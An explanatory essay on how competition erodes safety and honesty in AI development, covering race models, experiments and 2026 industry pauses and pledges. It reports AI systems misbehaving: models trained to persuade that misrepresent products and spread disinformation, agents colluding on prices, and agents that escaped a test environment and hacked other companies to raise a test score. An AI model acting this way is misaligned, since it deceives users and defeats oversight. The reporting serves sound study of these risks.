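# Scalable coordination that preserves human values under competitive pressure: proposed mechanisms and their problems

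## Why can competition destroy what every competitor values?

A collective-action problem is a situation in which each party does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Fishing fleets deplete a sea that every captain would like to keep well stocked. Neighbouring states pay for armies that neither would need if the other had none. This can happen even when no one is greedy or foolish. Each party may see where things are heading and still have no better move, because whoever holds back alone is worse off while the others free-ride, benefiting from that restraint without holding back themselves.

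The political scientist Allan Dafoe brought the problem to artificial intelligence in *AI Governance* (2020). He argues that developers who think they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. More generally, he argues, wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense enough competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice the value. He calls this value erosion, and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly.

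The systems at issue are mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Google's Gemini family. Developers train these models with software that runs huge amounts of text and other data through them and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve. Training takes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, which very large numbers of specialised chips supply. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and often count chips in H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Dafoe, who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the relation between compute and capability has been regular enough to forecast years ahead. A developer that stops adding compute can therefore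 roughly predict how far behind it will fall.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint (say, six more months of safety testing) and racing. The numbers below show how good each developer considers each outcome, counting everything it cares about, including safety.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

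If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both showed restraint. Neither developer can fix this alone, because switching to restraint while the other races would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.

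This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The version here leaves out repeated encounters, which can sometimes let rivals do better, and degrees of corner-cutting, which formal models of AI races include. The result also depends on the payoff of 5 for racing alone, and some of the disagreement about AI races is about how large that payoff is. If both developers came to believe that racing alone would end badly for the racer too, so that the 5 became a 2, each would prefer restraint as long as it expected restraint from the other, and the remaining problem would be whether they could trust each other.

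A promise cannot change any of the payoffs in the table as it stands. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum brought together Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace would be good, and that it would take some coordination. Amodei conceded that he preferred Hassabis's longer timelines. His reason for not simply slowing down was that "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace," according to the transcript published by The AI Daily Brief. The remark is weak evidence about motives, because an executive has an interest in describing his own speed as forced on him, but the reasoning is the same as A's in the right-hand column.

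### Choice and selection

Competition can erode a value by replacing the people who hold it, but it can also do so while they stay in place. These two processes often occur together and call for different remedies.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) uses the name of a demon from an Allen Ginsberg poem for systems that everyone hates and everyone keeps going. It includes an example of choice under pressure, which is what the payoff table describes. A garment manufacturer would like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would then bankrupt him. He keeps wages low even though he still cares about his workers.

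In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how selection could eliminate consciousness. He imagines minds that run on computers, can copy themselves, and can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised modules. Those that hand over more of it become more efficient and multiply. The process could end in an enormously productive economy with no conscious minds left in it. This could happen without anyone deciding that consciousness is not worth keeping, because the minds that would have kept it become a smaller and smaller share of the population.

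The same table can illustrate selection if its payoffs stand for growth. Suppose many firms, each permanently a restrainer or a racer, meet at random, and each type multiplies every round by its average payoff. If 90% of firms start as restrainers, restrainers average 2.7 in the first round and racers average 4.6, because racers mostly meet restrainers, whom they can exploit. The restrainers' share falls to 84% after one round, just under half after four, and about 5% after seven, even though no firm changes its policy.

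People who choose to sacrifice a value under competitive pressure but still hold it would welcome a deal that let them act on it, and the value comes back when the pressure lifts. If competition instead selects for actors who don't hold the value, the deal has to come before those actors dominate. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition can change what the dominant actors want. A later chance to stop competing then comes too late, because whoever gets to choose the future already has the altered values.

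Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from a given piece of land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Nobody at the time could have decided for humanity whether to make this change.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe gives Japan as an example. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated their cannon, and within about fifteen years a revolution had installed a government determined to modernise. The account is a little simplified, since guns never wholly vanished from Tokugawa Japan, but the argument requires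 only that a country chose to fall behind and could keep to that choice until a stronger one arrived. Japan's being an island also matters, because a state on the Asian steppe that tried the same thing would probably have met a stronger rival in much less than two centuries.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the selection argument to AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires variation, some retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread, and he thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies will give their AI agents different goals and constraints. For example, one firm tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so on average it does better,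 and other firms copy it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" as a broad technical term for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at humans' expense, with or without malice. This includes a system that automates a job and leaves people unemployed. The same standard would cover older labor-saving machines such as the power loom. The prediction that selfish systems will spread is therefore easier to support than it sounds, but the claim that their spread will lead to loss of human control needs a separate argument.

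Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that the danger of a superhuman machine depends on whether it evolved through natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Companies and their customers choose AI models deliberately, which looks more like dog breeding. This comparison is reassuring as long as buyers can see what they are getting, but Hendrycks's law-breaking agent wins when they can't see or prefer not to look.

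Competition has not yet eliminated everything that doesn't help competitors win. Alexander lists several brakes: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can push, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken all of them except coordination, which it could also help. Assadi adds that many countries continue to restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at some economic cost. He suspects that this freedom is temporary because two current conditions could end. Incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for the best-adapted institutions to take over before conditions change again. He acknowledges that this is speculation about the very long run, and it supports the claim that competition can destroy values better than the claim that it will.

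*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if we assume behaviour is about 95% selfish rather than 100%. One way to model this is to have each developer in the table give the other's payoff 5% of the weight it gives its own. Restraint with a restrained rival is then worth 3.15, while racing is still worth 5. Restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival only if that weight exceeds two-thirds. A little kindness may help a lot where temptations are small or the same people keep meeting, but a 5% weight doesn't change the better choice here.

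### Which values

"Human values" covers things of quite different standing. There is survival and safety, which nearly everyone wants. There is human control over the future, meaning that people can still decide where things go and correct mistakes; they could lose that in a sudden takeover, or bit by bit as they hand decisions to machines. And there are goods such as leisure, honesty, art or privacy, which people care about for their own sake and which may bring no competitive gain at all. (Honesty often does pay, where customers can check. The trouble starts when they cannot.)

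People disagree about which goods in that last group matter and how bad it would be to lose them. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and deliberately leaves open whether such a future is bad. Writers disagree about how good life in it would be. Farming shows why this is hard to settle. The foragers whom farmers displaced would hardly have chosen it, but most people alive today are richer and longer-lived than nearly all their ancestors and would not want to go back. A mechanism that protected the values of one moment forever would also harm people. The case for coordination is strongest for safety and for keeping the ability to choose, because people who agree on little else need both.

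### What a remedy has to do

Assadi sees only three conditions that could stop competitive pressure from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack, which would let a community ignore its rivals and survive. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, the chance of such an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives 80% to there being no world government, 70% to no strong coordination in that case, and 80% to no lasting defensive advantage if both are missing should put the figure at about 45% or more (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8), leaving aside extinction or an AI takeover before then. The percentages are only an illustration, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. He argues that dismissing the possibility requires a lot of confidence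 that at least one of the three conditions will be met.

Coordination can be that escape only if it is scalable, meaning that it still works with more parties, faster change and larger gains from cheating. Suppose we add to the payoff table an inspector who catches a racer with probability *q* and imposes a penalty that lowers the racer's payoff by *p*. Racing against a restrained rival then yields 5 − *qp* on average, while restraint yields 3, so restraint is the better choice once *qp* is greater than 2. Restraint is then also better against a rival who races, where a smaller expected penalty would be enough. With a penalty of 4, the inspector has to catch more than half of all violations.

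If the prize for racing alone rises from 5 to 50, which is plausible when the prize is a decisive lead in AI, the product *qp* must exceed 47. A penalty of 4 then fails to deter racing even if every violation is detected. Adding parties also makes full compliance less likely. If each party independently keeps the rules with a probability of 95%, two parties both comply about 90% of the time, and twenty all comply about 36% of the time. Speed is another problem. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, while people take years to negotiate and amend treaties.

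Two tests apply to any proposed mechanism, one for each letter. *Verification* is how parties find out whether the others are keeping the rules, and it determines *q*. *Enforcement* is the penalties and inducements that make keeping the rules worthwhile, and it determines *p*. Each can partly make up for weakness in the other, but if either *p* or *q* is zero, their product is zero.

The remaining test is *capture*, in which a rule or institution comes to serve those it should restrain, or those who run it. It has no letter in the table because the table leaves out the inspector, who also has interests. Alexander observes that the institutions that keep competition in check consist of people competing for jobs and status, so they can fall into the same traps. Making the institution stronger does not obviously help. Assadi warns that a move towards world government raises the risk of a global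 tyranny, which might last longer than past ones because no freer country would exist for comparison. This would be a case of lock-in, where nobody can any longer change the rulers or their values. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, the economist Robin Hanson expects any world governance strong enough to manage competition to decay slowly and take civilisation down with it, even without a tyrant. He would rather let competition continue and try to promote better competitors. Nobody knows how quickly such a body would decay, but without rivals, no healthier competitor could replace it, which is the usual check on decay.

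## How much does competition cut into safety and honesty?

The prisoner's dilemma shows that competition can reduce safety, but not by how much, because it gives each developer only two choices, to race or to hold back. Researchers can't observe the same AI industry without competition, so they have built models in which developers choose how much safety to give up. They have also run experiments in which people or language models (AI systems that produce text) compete for prizes and customers.

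### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

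A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.7. B could beat that by dropping its own safety to just under 0.3, and it would, since a roughly 30% chance of success is better than losing and getting nothing. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, so that B could win only by taking no precautions at all. This leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

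If enmity is only 0.5, A can maintain a safety level of 0.4. To win, B would have to go below 0.2, which would give it slightly less than a 20% chance of success. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to B, so B has no reason to go that low. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk of disaster. The paper's formulas yield these figures:

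| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. A smaller *µ* also raises it, because the teams' capabilities are then closer together and dropping precautions is more likely to change who wins. These percentages assume that each unit of safety reduces progress by exactly one unit and that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Nobody has measured either, so the percentages are not forecasts.

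### Is it safer not to know?

The top row of the table shows the model's surprising result that the danger grows as the teams learn more. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, which for large *µ* is more likely than every team being weak.

Even in this model, secrecy isn't always safer. In the third row, where enmity is lower and corner-cutting counts for more, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The conditions in the safest column are also out of reach. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to them, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is much less true of companies that can forecast a model's performance from the compute they use.

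In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, with a parameter called decisiveness that sets how much a lead improves the odds. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. In the case they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and cutting corners in a close race helps little when luck may decide it anyway.

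In the historical cases, both knowledge of a rival's progress and secrecy about it fed a race. The United States hurried its own satellite programme after Sputnik showed in 1957 that it was narrowly behind. Soviet leaders also boasted about missiles that outsiders could not count, and the United States built up so fast that by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Each case only illustrates one combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, so the cases don't test the model.

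Knowing each other's capabilities can also help rivals keep each other to a slower pace. The 2013 model leaves this out because its teams choose once and never respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. If each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a while, joint restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 result is therefore a good reason for caution about publicizing that rivals are nearly tied when small leads decide the race, but it is a weak argument against letting them check on one another, which any agreement to slow down would require.

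A close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, the laggard risks deploying an unsafe version, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. Whether it is safer to help a laggard or hold it back therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are, which is hard to judge from outside. In the same model, safety research can make states more willing to deploy the technology, which cancels some or even all of the safety benefit.

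### How much slower, and would a rule help?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

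The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research. The comparison is the model's own result, and it depends largely on the assumption that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower pace would gain much less if researchers can learn little about safety until the dangerous systems exist. Under the model's assumption, pace matters more than safety budgets. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute while the race continues lowers the risk only to about 54%.

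Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful that firms will hold back on their own. In their model, firms always race if the risk of disaster is low, may race or hold back if it is intermediate, and do not race forever if it is high, because a disaster would end their own profits too. One reason for the difference is that the labs in Gan's model fix their research share for the whole period, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival for sprinting by sprinting themselves. Whether real developers hold back therefore depends heavily on how quickly they notice what the others are doing and whether they believe the risk is high.

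A safety rule can also do harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but risk losing everything. Suppose they are 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, with a large prize. If everyone is unsafe, the average payoff is 1.5 × (1 − *p*) times what it would be if everyone were safe, where *p* is the probability of the loss. When *p* is below 0.33, developers do better on average if everyone is unsafe, and a safety rule only slows them down. When *p* is above 0.78, developers choose safety without a rule. A rule helps only between these values, where all developers would gain if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one.

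These averages cover only developers, and counting harm to bystanders would widen the range. The model is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about *p*.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that punishing unsafe developers can suppress useful innovation, while rewarding safe ones, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids that problem. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes another remedy, which is to punish unsafe conduct only when developers have voluntarily committed to safety.

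People playing such a race do not behave quite as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe moves also raised the chance that winning would end in a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no difference.

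In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their rival had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe moves more likely, though that result depended on the statistical model used. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how careful the same people would have been alone. Language models are not a good substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same game and found that they followed no common policy, and that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race.

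### What happens to honesty

Honesty is easier to study than catastrophe, because researchers can compare a sales pitch with the product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote product pitches, political campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty audience members, simulated by another AI system, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

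The table gives the results for text feedback. "Gain" is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored in contests with its untrained version. The other figures are the shares of messages that a third AI system flagged.

| Task and problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: flagged | Llama: gain | Llama: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
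| Elections: disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten flagged rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a material not listed in the product description. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

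The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but these come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

It is also unclear whether the models won more often because they were dishonest. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but barely won more often. Training a control model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much accuracy slips under any such training. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that falsehoods were the reason.

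No direct replication seems to have appeared, and the related studies from 2026 use different set-ups. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), one group of agents drifted towards using less text and giving less accurate answers, although nobody had told them how the market paid. The drift came from selection, not from a choice to deceive. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents bid for contracts and found that models built for step-by-step reasoning told more elaborate lies without winning more bids.

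The largest of these studies, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), used much stronger models. It examined 2,583 emails between 13 frontier models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year at a time. The models' instructions told them to run a profitable business and did not mention honesty. Automated judges flagged 12.6% of the emails for false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. About two-thirds of the flagged emails contained a false statement of fact. After receiving a flagged email, a model had 65% higher odds of sending one back. More capable models did no better or worse than weaker ones.

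Some of the falsehoods may have been mistakes, since the models' logged reasoning confirmed bad intent in only 33 of the 218 flagged cases where it was available. Li and colleagues also give no rate for the same models without competitors, so the 12.6% figure doesn't measure how much competition added. About a fifth of the flagged emails involved collusion, such as proposals to fix prices, which would have let the models avoid competition at their customers' expense.

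### When competition rewards safety

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Llama's social media posts won more often after training and contained less disinformation, so competition does not always favour the less honest message. The audiences judged each message by its text alone, whereas a real customer who orders a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it and warn others. Staff can apply similar pressure by refusing to work for a careless developer, which is part of the hope behind Amodei's "race to the top". Visible safety would change the choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone yields 5 and shared restraint yields 3, only if it brought in extra business worth more than 2.

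Simulations provide some evidence that better information can reduce deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared online markets in which AI sellers had only a reputation to lose with markets that added "warrants", a form of guarantee. With warrants, deception fell almost to zero when sellers faced higher fees or debts, and both sellers and buyers did better. But in a price war, the one pressure that came directly from competitors, deception rose back to about the level of the markets without warrants. Agents behave worse when honesty conflicts with profit, so *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) also proposes a remedy for the market's operator to apply, in this case penalties to a seller's reputation.

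Insurers could reward safety where customers cannot judge it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies insuring frontier developers against catastrophe would insist on minimum precautions, since they don't face the developers' trade-off between safety and other research. But it proposes making this insurance compulsory, because it holds that competition is currently driving a race to the bottom. A government would still have to impose the rule that the market would enforce.

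These rewards depend on someone being able to see the harm, trace it to a company and penalize that company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms of AI fall on third parties. People whose faces appear in fake sexual images, for example, are usually not the AI company's customers. Markets are therefore better suited to keeping product descriptions accurate than to preventing an unprecedented catastrophe. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds only limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

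## Can companies slow down without a law that binds their rivals?

Since 2023, most of the leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and the safeguards they will have ready before going further. At first, no law required these frameworks. A company that kept to a strict one while a rival had none would be at a disadvantage, so several companies included clauses that let them relax their commitments.

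OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards would have to stay stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic has broadened the conditions under which it may relax its own safety commitments. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. A year later, Anthropic wrote that if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers paused and others carried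 on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises a delay mainly when Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

A company can promise to keep its safeguards only as long as its rival does. This gives the rival a reason to keep its own, because dropping them would bring less of an advantage. But the promise works only if the rival notices it and cares, and one developer that ignores the arrangement can release everyone else from it.

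Companies have a mixed record on older pledges. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security but not disclosed it, so the scores are a better guide to what outsiders can confirm than to what companies did.

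At a 2024 summit in Seoul and in the months after, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks by the end of 2025. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but Fortune reported the next year that the team never received it. These are only a few cases, but companies seem to find it easier to publish a document than to give up something they could use to compete.

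### Asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and signatures later passed 1,300. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI progress without stopping it. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

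The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says this won the letter much of its support, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down or how great the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superhuman AI could wipe humanity out, objected to the letter's vagueness about the danger. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out and hack companies, when many signatories had human extinction in mind.

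About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. The letter bound nobody, and signing it required little sacrifice. It is more useful as evidence of how people inside the companies see their position. They described a prisoner's dilemma, writing that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

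OpenAI did stop some of its work alone, though. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

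OpenAI later wrote that it had made the September pause "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. The pause lasted eleven days and did not stop the company from selling. On 29 September, while its strongest models were idle, OpenAI presented new products at its annual developer conference. Rivals had no obvious reason to follow, because OpenAI was repairing its own containment, not proposing that everyone slow down. The episode shows that a company will pause briefly when its own systems fail badly enough to endanger it, but a slowdown for the sake of everyone else is much harder to justify to investors.

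### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, the head of Anthropic proposed slowing the whole industry (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a single-minded group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

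Amodei's first step was *embedded evaluators*. A company gives people from an outside body, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. These evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

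Anthropic committed only to the first step. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The arrangement has already produced information that competitors and governments would otherwise lack. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Evaluators make it more likely that someone notices a broken promise, but they only check and report, so the company still decides whether to stop a model.

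Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed to the essay's plan within hours, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington dismissed the proposal as a hoax. The other chief executives gave up nothing by agreeing, since under the plan they would slow down only if everyone did.

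The Trump administration preferred a voluntary pact. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), including internal monitoring, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

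The accord spread one of Amodei's ideas, outside evaluation, to companies that had never promised it. It also brought in xAI, few of whose staff had signed the July letter. But it covers how companies check themselves, and they can comply without slowing down. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which is consistent with both views.

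### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered in November

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced steps that did affect Anthropic's speed. The company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) for its next model from November to at least January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff could use it at once. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human guidance.

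Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. Amodei said the company had used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

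These steps don't bind Anthropic for long, since Amodei called them experiments and not permanent commitments. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the six-week delay "very substantial in a race" where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading less than two weeks before, rose about 8% that morning, although one morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence.

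The 14-day wait probably sets Anthropic back much less than the delay does. Anthropic still has its previous model during those two weeks, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so the company loses 2.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the loss would be seven days. The company therefore loses more time to the wait as AI does more of the research, which is also when the wait matters most and the company will be most tempted to give it up.

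Amodei chose a 14-day wait for his own company but suggested a legal rule of 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), which attributed the gap to pressure to keep pace. If a new model speeds up work by 20%, a 75-day wait sets a company back 12.5 days. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would act as Amodei did if he wanted restraint but could not rely on others to show it. So would someone who wanted credit for caution while giving up little, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right.

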